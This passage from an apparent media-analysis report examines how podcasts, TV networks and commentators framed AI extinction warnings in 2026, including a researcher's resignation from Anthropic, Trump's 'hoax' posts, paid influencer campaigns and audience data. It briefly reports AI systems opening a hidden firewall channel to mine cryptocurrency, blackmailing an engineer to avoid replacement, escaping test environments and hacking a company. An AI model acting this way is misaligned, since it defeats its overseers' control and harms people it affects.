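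The conservative host Megyn Kelly, who also used to work for Fox News, gave the extinction frame a long hearing on 29 April 2026. Her guest was Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology and appears in a documentary, *The AI Doc*. In StationLM's *James Comey and Violent Threats Against Trump* (2026), a transcript of the whole episode, Harris argues as follows:

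1. Each company and country fears losing to a rival more than it fears a disaster that would hurt everyone, so all of them cut corners on safety.
2. AI systems already do dangerous things that nobody told them to do. One at the Chinese company Alibaba opened a hidden channel through the firewall and began to mine cryptocurrency. In a test at Anthropic, another blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced.
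3. AI can help to build better AI, whereas nuclear weapons can't design better nuclear weapons, so the danger may grow quickly.
4. If America and China keep racing, neither will control the result, and "AI will win".

Harris and Sacks both start from the race with China. Sacks concludes that America must speed up, while Harris wants Trump and Xi Jinping to agree on limits, reasoning that neither wants a machine to take his job. Harris also blamed a "tiny handful of soon to be trillionaires", language that would fit on *War Room*. Kelly imagined Trump in the Oval Office learning that AI, not China or Iran, had bombed an American city.

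### Hype and doom on the left

Left-wing critics of the AI companies have to decide how much of the companies' own talk to believe. Repeating warnings about superintelligence could help the companies sell their products, but laughing at the warnings is dangerous if superintelligence is a real prospect. *Pod Save America*, the main show of the liberal company Crooked Media, presented this choice in an episode on 16 August 2026. The description of the episode, *AI Apocalypse... Now?* (Crooked Media, 2026), asks whether AI will destroy the world or "could it all just be a bubble?" The host and Casey Newton, who edits the technology newsletter *Platformer*, discussed "eccentric billionaires", America's weak guardrails and AI models that are learning to outsmart their creators.

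The Irish Times columnist who wrote about Rogan's virgin computer firmly believes AI is a bubble. He considers superintelligence hardly more plausible than the Second Coming and thinks the idea survives because it attracts investment. He expects an economic collapse when investors stop believing in it. The investor and activist Roger McNamee, who blames Reagan-era deregulation for the industry's power, similarly told Woolf that companies began to talk about doom because they needed to raise trillions of dollars. He said that a statistical process applied to stored data could not threaten human existence. The only way he could see AI doing so was through mass unemployment followed by a bloody revolution.

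Critics outside the left's shows also make this argument. On 26 June 2026 the computer scientist Cal Newport told the public television programme *Amanpour and Company* that AI executives were, as PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026) describes it, stoking fear about their own technology. Newport and Palihapitiya both accuse companies of exaggerating, but the *All-In* hosts worry mainly that the fear will lead to regulation, while McNamee worries mainly that it will lead to investment.

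The need to attract investors might explain why a chief executive talks about doom, but not why people outside the companies want the industry stopped. McNamee's technical point about how a system works inside doesn't establish what it can do once people connect it to bank accounts and computer networks. By his description, the Alibaba system was also a statistical process.

Other left-leaning speakers take loss of control seriously. Harris told Kelly that Senator Bernie Sanders and Susan Rice, who worked for Obama and Biden, had signed the same declaration on AI as Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. The declaration's first principle is to keep humans in charge, and it also opposes concentrated wealth and power. Harris jokingly calls the signatories the "Bernie to Bannon coalition". Public ownership is also linked to both sides. The title of a June 2026 All-In segment on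 nationalising AI named both Trump and Sanders.

### General-interest shows

Tristan Harris's interview with Kelly was one of many. On Steven Bartlett's *The Diary of a CEO* on 27 November 2025, he warned that the world had two years before everything changed and that people should start protesting, according to The Singju Post's transcript (2025). In Pivot's *The AI Dilemma with Tristan Harris* (2025), released on 23 December, he and Scott Galloway talked more about lost jobs and young people who befriend chatbots. He discussed the companies' incentives in On with Kara Swisher's *Why the AI Race Is Leaving Humans Behind with Tristan Harris* (2026) on 26 March. His conversation with Chris Williamson on 2 April covered, among other subjects, executives who are reportedly building bunkers (The Singju Post, 2026). He appeared on CNN's *Amanpour* (2026) on 7 April. Three days later, in *Escaping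 an Anti-Human Future* (Harris, 2026), Sam Harris, who is not a relative, asked him about chief executives' indifference to extinction.

These seven programmes, all within five months, reached audiences with largely different politics. Swisher and Kelly had booked the same man, and several of the interviews coincided with the release of his film. Someone who heard the warning on both shows might still conclude that left and right had reached it separately. A tour like this is an easy way to spread a frame across party lines, but it is poor evidence that hosts on each side had been thinking about extinction before they interviewed him.

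Altman has used the same circuit. In July 2025 he told Von that "no one knows what happens next", according to Lichtenberg (2025) in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*. A listener could take this as honest doubt or as the doom-laden salesmanship that McNamee describes, and can't tell which it was from the words alone.

Lex Fridman's podcast, on which he interviews scientists and executives for hours at a time, provides the fullest record of both sides of the debate. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to break his guests' arguments into premises, including unstated ones. Two people checked the results for thirty of the speakers. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. On employment, 66 conclusions were optimistic and 36 pessimistic. One guest can contribute several conclusions,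 so these figures don't show how many guests held each view, and Fridman's guests are not a representative sample of experts.

One guest, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argued that catastrophic risks are manageable. He said each person will have an AI assistant at least as clever as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and it will block the attempt as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expected advances to spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Another guest, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He said the most complex software ever written would have to run without a single bug for a century or more while the system rewrote itself, with no second chance after a fatal mistake.

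Koçak and colleagues found that LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about the present state of the technology and how bad extinction would be, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Most disputes about existential risk on the show followed the same pattern, but arguments about AI companions did not. Eugenia Kuyda, who makes AI companions, said that they reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not deny her measurements, but he doubted that relief from an artificial partner was what people should want. New evidence could in principle change LeCun's or Yampolskiy's mind, but it would do much less to resolve Huberman's objection, or Allen's.

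### From the booking to the clip

Hosts do much of their framing when they choose guests. Kelly said at the start of her episode that she had refused to book Harris unless he could offer real solutions, because she did not want to depress everybody. Her condition was reasonable for her listeners' sake, but it rules out guests who think disaster is likely whatever people do, and those who think there is nothing to solve. That leaves guests who offer a warning with a hopeful ending, as Harris did when he told her that "clarity creates agency".

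Long episodes also give guests time to develop an argument. This one lasted 104 minutes, and Harris had much of the second hour. He drew comparisons with nuclear arms control, the treaty that saved the ozone layer, countries ruined by oil wealth and the Saxon mercenaries who took over from the people who had hired them. He also had time to raise and answer the objection that all this sounds like science fiction. Pessimists may benefit more than optimists from the extra time. On Fridman's show, Koçak and colleagues found an average of 5.85 premises behind each pessimistic conclusion and 5.47 behind each optimistic one, though the difference is small.

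Most hosts know little about AI, so errors and weak claims can go unchallenged. Kelly introduced a clip from the documentary as something that had happened at Anthropic, although the first experiment in it tested an OpenAI model. Later she asked a good question, whether engineers could seal off the controls of nuclear weapons so that no computer could get in. Harris replied that Anthropic's latest model, Claude Mythos, could hack into any computer system. His evidence was that it had found a flaw in a widely used operating system that everyone had missed for 27 years, which is remarkable but doesn't show that it could hack into every system. He then said that the existing arsenal runs on old, custom-made equipment, and that the danger would come when a modernisation programme connected it to networks. A specialist in nuclear command might have asked how he knew the programme would do that,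 but Harris moved on to jobs.

The audience's trust in the host may extend to the guest. Kelly told another guest that day, who was recovering from surgery, that her listeners had been praying for him. She recommended her own mattress during the break, and afterward said of Harris, "thank God for Tristan". Her listeners have known her in this way for years, and Harris for perhaps an hour. Republicans who get news from podcasts are more likely than Democrats who do to trust it more than other news, so an endorsement like Kelly's could persuade them more than the same words in a newspaper. The same trust could also help Sacks when he tells his listeners that the fear is a fraud.

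Editors and fans then cut the conversation into clips, which can have quite different subjects. *‘I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched’* (Roytburg, 2025) presented Carlson's interview with Altman as a story about a troubled inventor. According to Pirate Wires (2025), the interview went viral largely because of five minutes in which Carlson questioned Altman about the death of a former OpenAI researcher. Two months later, Carlson's network put part of the discussion of morality on YouTube as *Sam Altman’s Dystopian Vision to Replace God With AI* (2025). Altman had described no such vision in the exchanges about philosophers and ethicists. The network added the religious frame in its title, so people who saw only the title in their feeds saw only that frame.

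A clip can also lead people to the full interview. A blogger at Power Line (2024), a conservative site, had never listened to Rogan because the episodes are so long. Then a very short clip of Andreessen saying that he left a meeting with Biden's officials ready to endorse Trump intrigued him enough to watch the whole conversation over a couple of days. Megyn Kelly's staff made it easier to hear Harris's full interview by releasing it separately as *Tristan Harris on Why Giant AI Companies’ Rush to Market*, without the first hour on an assassination attempt and the indictment of James Comey.

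### Who pays

Ordinary advertisers pay for most of these shows. Kelly's sponsors that day sold business insurance, mattresses and a weight-loss supplement, and none had an obvious interest in AI policy. Political money is more visible in short posts and videos by influencers, who often have no previous connection with AI.

*A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers* (Lorenz, *Wired*, 2026) describes an Instagram video of 1 April by Melissa Strahle, who posts about family life and fashion to 1.4 million followers. Standing in front of an American flag, she called for investment in "American-made AI". She labelled the video an advertisement but did not say who had paid for it. The money came from Build American AI, a non-profit tied to Leading the Future, a super PAC with AI industry backers. The campaign also encouraged influencers to talk about the threat that Chinese AI poses to jobs,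 privacy and national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. Build American AI had about $50 million in cash by the end of August 2026, when it announced advertising in favour of data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). That sum covers all its work, and payments to influencers may be a small part of it.

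A larger operation seems to have run on X for more than a year. For Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Philip Dowdell followed the shortened links in influencers' posts. The links passed through a tracking address, with codes for the influencer and the campaign, before reaching the promoted article. Dowdell connected that address to Urban Legend, a right-wing marketing firm that pays creators for each click or other action. He found more than 80 influencers who had probably taken money, mostly without disclosing it, to promote articles about AI in at least two dozen campaigns.

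The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI are "woke" and that the Trump administration is right about selling chips to China. Only three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI. The "race with China" frame can evidently serve opposite purposes, since Strahle's sponsors used it to warn about Chinese AI while these influencers defended selling Nvidia's chips to Chinese buyers.

The tracking links are good evidence of a commercial arrangement, but they do not identify the client behind each campaign. One post named Build American AI. Other campaigns were connected to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to Sacks. Urban Legend declined to comment, and Radauskas (2026) treats the findings as allegations in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*. Model Republic is a project of a watchdog group critical of the AI industry, so it had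 more motive to look for this network than for a similar one on the other side. It would also be unfair to assume that podcast hosts who make the same arguments are paid to make them.

Supporters of AI regulation spend money on persuasion too. In July 2026 Public First Action announced a $15 million project to win support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). On *All-In*, Calacanis cited an article that put the funding of groups warning about existential risk at $1.6 billion, and said that some of it paid for YouTube and TikTok videos. That figure isn't comparable to the $50 million held by Build American AI, because it is a critic's estimate of the money behind a whole field of organisations, while the $50 million is one group's bank balance in an election year.

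## How outlets covered the extinction warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 a researcher's warning that AI could kill everyone became a leading story on television, news sites and podcasts. Because so many outlets covered it in the same fortnight, their coverage is easier to compare directly than scattered podcast episodes are. For the first few days commentators on the left and the right reacted in much the same way, though the hosts of *All-In* were already arguing that somebody had manufactured the panic. After President Trump called the danger a hoax on 14 September, writers on several right-leaning sites made similar arguments.

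### From a resignation to a "hoax"

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He evidently expected publicity, since he gave *The Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*.

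Senior colleagues still at Anthropic backed him almost at once. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that employees in more senior roles were generally more worried.

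AI researchers had given the same warnings before, but to smaller audiences. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days, and Fortune (2026) put it above 150 million by 10 September.

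Lichtenberg offers two explanations for Coxon's huge audience. Many Americans had turned against data centres since February, so they were readier to hear bad news about AI. There may also have been an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more of them repeat it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience is not evidence for or against what Coxon said. Coxon himself attributed the attention to timing, after a run of incidents in which AI systems had escaped from their test environments.

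That weekend the heads of three rival companies called for restraint or more government oversight. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a 3,800-word essay on 12 September asking for slower development. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes his fear that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet". He pointed to a July attack in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and asked for government help with international coordination. Elon Musk also wanted more oversight.

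Trump had already said that he had no concerns about AI. On 13 September, in Ireland, he called the people who wanted to slow it down a negative force, according to *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026). The next day, in a series of posts on his own network, Truth Social, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. He grouped the warnings with climate change, the Russia investigation and his two impeachments.

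On the same day, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at the *All-In* Summit in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump assured the crowd that "the robots will not be taking over", as Basu recounts. By 15 September, Vice President Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson had backed the president, while Democrats were calling on Congress to act.

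### Six days without a party line

The early reactions did not follow party lines. Gilmour (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher’s Apocalyptic Warning That AI May ‘Kill Us All’ Sends Chills*, collected some of them for Mediaite, a site that covers the media. Jon Favreau, a former speechwriter for Barack Obama, and Bill Ackman, an investor who supports Trump, both replied with one word, "Concerning". The conservative podcaster Patrick Bet-David told his followers that Coxon's post was worth reading, and compared superintelligence to nuclear weapons because no country would trust an enemy to stop. Senator Ted Cruz sided with David Sacks against state AI laws in 2025, but Lichtenberg reports that Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours.

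Television channels on both sides of politics interviewed Coxon. He told Bret Baier of the conservative channel Fox News that there was "hard proof that we don't know how to control" very intelligent AI systems, and he told Ari Melber of the left-leaning MS NOW that it could be "lights out" for humanity. He also appeared with Anderson Cooper on CNN.

Kurtz (2026), Fox News's media columnist, described these interviews in *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee's viral post* on 13 September, the day before Trump's posts. He made fun of a media flood that began with one post by "a guy no one's ever heard of", and asked why Anthropic and OpenAI did not simply "hit the brakes on their own". He wrote that journalists had little idea how serious the danger was, because the experts disagreed, and that the sheer volume of coverage had added to the sense of crisis. He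 did not say the danger was false, and someone who believed Coxon could share his complaint about agenda-setting.

Other people attacked Coxon himself. Gary Marcus, a researcher who has long criticised exaggerated claims about AI, defended Coxon in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) against critics "apparently on the right" who had spread falsehoods about how long he worked at Anthropic and, without real evidence, called him a Democratic operative. Marcus thinks the idea of human extinction by 2030 is absurd, and he complained that the media rarely separated what Coxon had seen at work from what Coxon was guessing.

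Some of Trump's opponents had linked the warning to him before he called it a hoax. On 11 September, the anti-Trump outlet Lincoln Square released *Jared Yates Sexton Joins It's the End! ... of the Week* (Burns and Sexton, 2026). The show's description lamented a 10 per cent chance that AI would kill everyone by the end of the decade while Trump was "in charge". This claim appears to combine Coxon's date with Hubinger's probability. Hubinger had said "within the next decade", meaning by 2036.

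The hosts of *All-In* were the most openly hostile to the warnings that week. According to Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, they spent much of their episode three days before Trump's call to the summit presenting the alarm as an organised campaign by "doomers". They called it a "psyop" motivated by the approaching election and by the threat that freely available open-source models posed to companies that charge for theirs.

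### The networks on 14 September

By Monday morning, the main story was that the industry's own leaders had called for a slowdown. Savannah Guthrie opened NBC's *Today* with "Doomsday warning!" and said developers thought "humanity itself is at risk". When she asked Josh Tyrangiel of *The Atlantic* how worried people should be, he answered "Extremely worried" and described the attack on Hugging Face. On ABC's *World News Tonight*, David Muir began with Trump "rejecting the new and dire warnings about AI", even as three rivals agreed it was time to slow down.

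Those quotations come from *Networks embrace their latest form of panic*, a Fox News opinion column in which Graham (2026) accuses the networks of offering "Forecasts, not facts". Graham dates Muir's words to 15 September, but the bulletin probably went out on the 14th, because Bonilla (2026) was already criticising an introduction by Muir at 1.11 a.m. on the 15th, in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*. Bonilla writes for *NewsBusters*, whose parent organisation says it fights media falsehoods to defend "Judeo-Christian values". He thought ABC and NBC were repeating "hysterical fears" to help the AI industry get rules that would suit it, and praised CBS for letting viewers make up their own minds.

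"Doomerism" is a harsh description of the introduction that Graham quotes. Muir gave Trump's position before the companies', and included Trump's claim that the only guardrail AI needs is a president with a high IQ. Muir made one apparent mistake, attributing the estimate of more than 10 per cent to "a former AI researcher" when it came from Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic.

Muir opened with the president, so viewers also got a party cue before he had explained what the warnings were. The president's rejection was news that ABC could hardly have left out, but a bulletin that gave both sides equal weight could still have made the subject look like a dispute about Trump.

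It is hard to say how much time each channel gave to the warnings, or how typical these quotations are, because most of the monitoring comes from partisan groups that look for the other side's faults, such as *NewsBusters* and the left-leaning Media Matters. Before September, Media Matters' *Artificial Intelligence and Data Centers* had reported that Fox personalities blamed "far-left activists" and China for opposition to data centres. Both groups can quote a broadcast accurately and still give a false impression of the rest of it.

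Nobody seems to have published a neutral count of airtime for these two weeks, although the method exists. The GDELT Project's *Tracking @realDonaldTrump 2025-2026 Across CNN, MSNBC/MSNOW & Fox News* measures how many seconds each channel displayed on-screen text referring to Trump's account. On 26 April 2026, the day after a shooting at the White House correspondents' dinner, it found 3,670 seconds on Fox, 3,262 on CNN and 1,203 on MS NOW. Searching for Coxon's name in the same way would show which channels covered him most, but not whether they took him seriously.

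### The case that someone manufactured the panic

The sceptics were not all on the right. Karl Bode, a critic of corporate media, argued on 24 September that the technology industry had "convinced the press to hyperventilate" about doomsday. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026), he also accused the press of telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness. Coxon and his colleagues made no such claim in their statements, which were about control. But Bode agrees with them that AI could kill people, through its hasty adoption, and Marcus thinks that talk of the end of the world has made the real harms worse. Both see the panic as a distraction from dangers that need attention, whereas Sacks sees it as a pretext for regulation.

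To illustrate how regulatory capture could work, suppose a law required a $20 million safety review for each powerful new model. OpenAI and Anthropic could pay, but a start-up with $10 million could not, nor could volunteers who give their models away. The leading companies could therefore sincerely believe in the danger and still profit from the law. The warnings may also help sell the product, as Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*.

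Coxon answered that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. His answer is incomplete because he still owns equity in OpenAI, although calling OpenAI reckless would be unlikely to raise the value of that equity. The argument from self-interest is also weaker against a general slowdown than against an expensive review, because a slowdown would hold back the leading companies too. The Associated Press linked a fall in share prices on 14 September to the prospect of slower construction.

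Trump's argument for distrusting the executives conflicts with his allies' argument that regulation would protect the leading companies from competition. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If he is right about what the rules would do, the executives who asked for them were acting against their own financial interests.

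The Axios journalists who reported the first warnings also replied that they had spent months talking to dozens of people inside the companies and found them increasingly "spooked". This is evidence that the fear is sincere, but outsiders can't check those conversations, and sincere people can be wrong. The journalists conceded that such vague warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise".

Kurtz's question about the brakes is harder to answer, because people who truly believed they would kill everyone might be expected to stop. The companies' defence is that a rival would carry on if they stopped. Coxon described the same pressure from the inside, telling Axios that companies in a race "have to cut corners", though he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. The defence is reasonable and explains why Altman asked for international coordination, but a company with no intention of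 stopping would say the same thing.

Coxon posted exactly eight weeks before the midterms, when data centres were already a campaign issue. Hallas (2026) reported in the conservative *Washington Examiner* article *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested the resignation itself was "orchestrated". Pinsker (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Psyops* on the right-leaning site PJ Media, listed "AI doomerism" among the political events that are not what they seem. The newspaper exclusive and the quick support from colleagues do look prepared.

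Preparing for publicity is normal, though, and doesn't show that a party was involved. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the risk in May 2023, eighteen months before the next national election. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" development. A Democratic operation would also have gained little from alarming Ted Cruz, a Republican senator. Messages or payments linking Coxon to a campaign would be better evidence of a political motive, and Sacks's side has not produced any.

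The sceptics also point to earlier predictions that failed. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Cal Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. The engineer was wrong, which is reason for some suspicion of anyone else who gives a date for superintelligence.

Failed predictions of extinction are weaker evidence, because nobody would be alive to record a correct one. If Hubinger meant just above 10 per cent, his estimate leaves a nearly 90 per cent chance that people will still be here in 2036, when many will say he was wrong. Forecasts of AI's abilities are a fairer test, and they have both overestimated and underestimated progress. Hinton had expected general AI to take decades but brought his estimate forward in 2023, and insiders told Axios that the technology keeps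 improving faster than they had thought possible.

Trump's comparison with climate change appealed to several conservative writers. In *Climate Exchange*, a post on the right-leaning site Twitchy, Gordon K (2026) complained of alarmism and coordinated messages in the media. In *The AI apocalypse is the media's latest scare campaign. Don't buy it*, another opinion column for Fox, Gainor (2026) blamed fears of both AI and climate change on a "Fear Industrial Complex" of media, activists and politicians. Sacks had used a similar phrase, "Doomer Industrial Complex". The most persuasive version of this argument is that frightening stories attract audiences and emergencies give politicians a reason to ask for more power, so both the media and politicians have a motive to repeat an alarm before checking it.

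The comparison with climate warnings will mostly convince people who already think those warnings were false, though the planet has warmed. The cases also differ because Amodei and Altman were warning about their own products, whereas oil executives did not lead the campaign against carbon emissions. People who trust insiders may find the AI warnings more credible for that reason, while those who suspect a sales pitch will find them less credible.

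### Who led whom

Others had publicly doubted such warnings before Trump did. In October 2025, Kurtz asked in *Apocalypse Now?* (2025) why the media were "suddenly freaking out about AI", although he found the newspaper column that prompted the question "pretty frightening". *AI out of control?* (Kurtz, 2026) appeared in February 2026 with a video in which Suzanne Scott, the chief executive of Fox News Media, said there was too much "doomerism" in talk about AI. Newport made his case on public television in June. The table shows when three of the arguments appeared in September's dispute and just before it.

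| Argument | Before Trump's posts | Trump, 14 September | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody organised the panic | *All-In*, about 11 September | A "SICK conspiracy" | Pinsker, 15 September; Sacks in Hallas, 16 September |
| AI companies want rules that protect them | All-In, 21 August | The rules would bankrupt them | Bonilla, 15 September |
| We have heard such warnings before | Newport, 9 September, on AI | Climate change | Gordon K and Graham, 18 September; Gainor, 1 October |

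The claim of a conspiracy appeared first on *All-In*, whose hosts were well placed to pass it on to the White House. Sacks is co-chair of the president's science council, and David Friedberg is a member. Basu reports that Chamath Palihapitiya was a possible choice for the new post of AI czar. Sacks had already influenced Trump's policy. In May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House, which considered checking new models before release, but Trump weakened a plan for 90-day reviews after Sacks and industry leaders objected. A White House spokesman told Basu that the president listens to many experts.

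But Trump already opposed AI regulation. He had revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, and he had been calling things hoaxes for years. He probably took a story about who was behind the warnings from the hosts and added it to his own grievances. Graham and Gordon K seem to have taken the comparison with climate change from Trump, since they published theirs four days after his posts. But the comparison is an obvious one for a conservative to make, and they could have thought of it without him.

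Pinsker's headline appeared the day after Trump's posts but used the podcast's word, "psyop", rather than the president's "hoax". Right-leaning writers may therefore have been following *All-In* directly. Trump made dismissing the danger a matter of party loyalty. Until 14 September, a loyal Republican could call it "scary as hell" without contradicting the president.

Fox's opinion writers became more dismissive. Kurtz left the question open on 13 September, whereas Gainor told readers in a 1 October headline not to "buy it". They are different writers, so the contrast doesn't prove that Trump changed anyone's mind. Fox also didn't take a uniform position. Graham's column linked to a Fox article suggesting that the stakes could be "far higher" than with the Y2K bug.

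*Fox News tries to cool conservative anger over AI* (Tesfaye, 2026), published in the left-leaning *Salon* on 29 September, describes the channel's opinion hosts Greg Gutfeld, Jesse Watters, Laura Ingraham and Will Cain as "pushing back" while data centres became an issue in the midterms. Many conservatives disliked having data centres near their homes, so on this account the hosts were siding with Trump against part of their own audience. If that is right, it would be a clear case of opinion leaders trying to bring voters into line with a politician. But *Salon* is critical of Fox, and anger over data centres is not the same as fear of extinction.

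According to Basu, employees of the AI companies now worry that any warning about catastrophe will sound like opposition to Trump. The president has also tried to control the vocabulary used even at Fox. In *Donald Trump Skewers Fox News Host For Failing To Use His Moniker*, Bahney (2026) reports that on 28 November Trump rebuked the host Shannon Bream for saying "AI" on air instead of the name he had given it, and demanded "ACCURACY in Language!"

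## Who sees AI risk content, and what watching such content does

About a third of American adults get at least some news from podcasts, and in early October 2026 more than four in five were hearing news about AI. Studies of films and news videos suggest that frightening accounts of a danger make people more worried immediately afterwards. There is much less evidence that the worry lasts or changes what people want governments to do, and hardly any of that evidence comes from podcasts.

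### Podcasts and influencers, by age and party

Most Americans now get news on digital devices. *News Platform Fact Sheet* (Atske, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,166 adults from late August 2026, in which 88 per cent said they got news from phones, computers or tablets at least sometimes, and 63 per cent said the same of television. These answers describe devices rather than outlets, so someone who watches a Fox News clip on a phone counts as getting digital news.

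In August 2025, Pew asked about podcasts and "news influencers", which it defined as people with a large social media following who often post about news or political or social issues. The table combines figures from *Podcasts and News Fact Sheet* (Coleman, 2025) and *News Influencers Fact Sheet* (Coleman, 2025). Each party's figure includes independents who lean towards it.

| Group | Get news from podcasts at least sometimes | Regularly get news from influencers |
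|---|---|---|
| All adults | 32% | 21% |
| Aged 18–29 | 39% | 38% |
| Aged 30–49 | 39% | 23% |
| Aged 50–64 | 29% | 16% |
| Aged 65 and over | 18% | 8% |
| Republicans | 33% | 21% |
| Democrats | 32% | 22% |

Age matters far more than party in where people get news. The share of all adults who get news from podcasts has risen from 22 per cent in 2020, while the share who get it from influencers did not change between 2024 and 2025. TikTok has grown faster among the young. Matsa (2026) reports in *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* that 39 per cent of adults under 30 now regularly get news there, up from 9 per cent in 2020. Older Americans vote at higher rates than younger ones, so a podcast tour like Tristan Harris's will miss many of the voters politicians count on.

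Republicans and Democrats use podcasts equally often but favour different shows and outlets. Florida Daily's *Survey Highlights Sharp Contrast in News Sources for GOP vs. Democratic Voters* gives Pew figures for regular news sources. Newsmax, a conservative channel, was a regular source for 15 per cent of Republicans and 1 per cent of Democrats. For the Daily Wire, a conservative site with several podcasts, the shares were 12 and 2 per cent. *The Joe Rogan Experience* and CBS News were each regular sources for 22 per cent of Republicans, compared with 57 per cent for Fox News.

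Estimates of the podcast audience depend on the question asked. Pew's 32 per cent includes people who get news from podcasts only "sometimes". The Reuters Institute's *The changing shape and new economics of news podcasting* reports that about 15 per cent of Americans use a news podcast in a given week, and that fewer than 2 per cent of people across the countries surveyed call podcasts their main source of news. Users of news podcasts tend to be younger and better educated than other people online, and very interested in news. Many of them will have read about a warning such as Jacob Coxon's before they hear a host discuss it, and some told the Reuters Institute that they use podcasts to learn more about news they already know.

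General-interest shows can reach people who don't follow the news, and podcasts of all kinds have a much larger weekly audience. The Reuters Institute cites a 2026 survey by Edison Research in which 45 per cent of Americans listened to or watched a podcast each week. Pew Research Center's *Study shows Americans now listen to podcasts more than talk radio* puts podcasts just ahead in listening time, with 40 per cent of the hours Americans spend on spoken-word audio against 39 per cent for talk radio. But radio is still a more common source of news, with 44 per cent of adults getting news from it at least sometimes, 12 points more than from podcasts.

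### The largest shows

Joe Rogan reaches more Americans than most news organisations do. BBC News' *Social media now main source of news in US, research suggests* reports that almost a quarter of Americans saw his content in a single week, according to a 2025 Reuters Institute survey. Kyabram Free Press' *US news consumers are turning to Joe Rogan, AI chatbots* gives one-fifth, apparently for the same finding, so both figures are probably rounded from a number in between. In that week, which followed Trump's inauguration in January 2025, 14 per cent of the sample came across Tucker Carlson discussing the news.

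These people said they had "come across" Rogan or Carlson, which could mean a three-hour interview or a half-minute clip. The Reuters Institute's 2026 country report, *United States*, warns that its survey figures for news brands are not the same as audience ratings or web statistics and don't measure how long people spent with a brand. The numbers also rely on memory, and someone who sees Rogan's face in a feed every day may remember watching him last week when it was really last month.

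The figures also don't measure how many people heard about AI. Even a regular listener could easily have missed Rogan's twelve minutes on AI safety in June 2025.

Campaigners can get far more views by paying YouTube creators than by posting on their own channels. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that all the videos on one organisation's YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million. An episode of the popular science show *SciShow* sponsored by the campaign group ControlAI drew 1.8 million. Paying creators is a change of strategy, since for years donors had mostly funded work that urged elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The view counts help explain the change, but they don't show how much of a video people watched or whether they believed it.

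### Who was hearing about AI in October 2026

Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports a survey conducted from 1 to 5 October, about three weeks after Amodei, Altman and Musk called for restraint or more oversight. Navigator is a progressive polling project that advises campaigners on messaging, but there is little obvious room for partisan slant in its questions about news exposure. The survey found that 83 per cent of Americans were hearing news about AI, and 34 per cent said they were hearing an equal mix of positive and negative stories.

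People often didn't know who was behind those stories. Dario Amodei, whose essay helped set off the dispute, was unfamiliar to 83 per cent, and Sam Altman to 65 per cent. Most people probably noticed that somebody in the industry had warned of danger, but not who. That matters for the argument that listeners discount a warning because its author runs an AI company, since they can only do so if they know where it came from.

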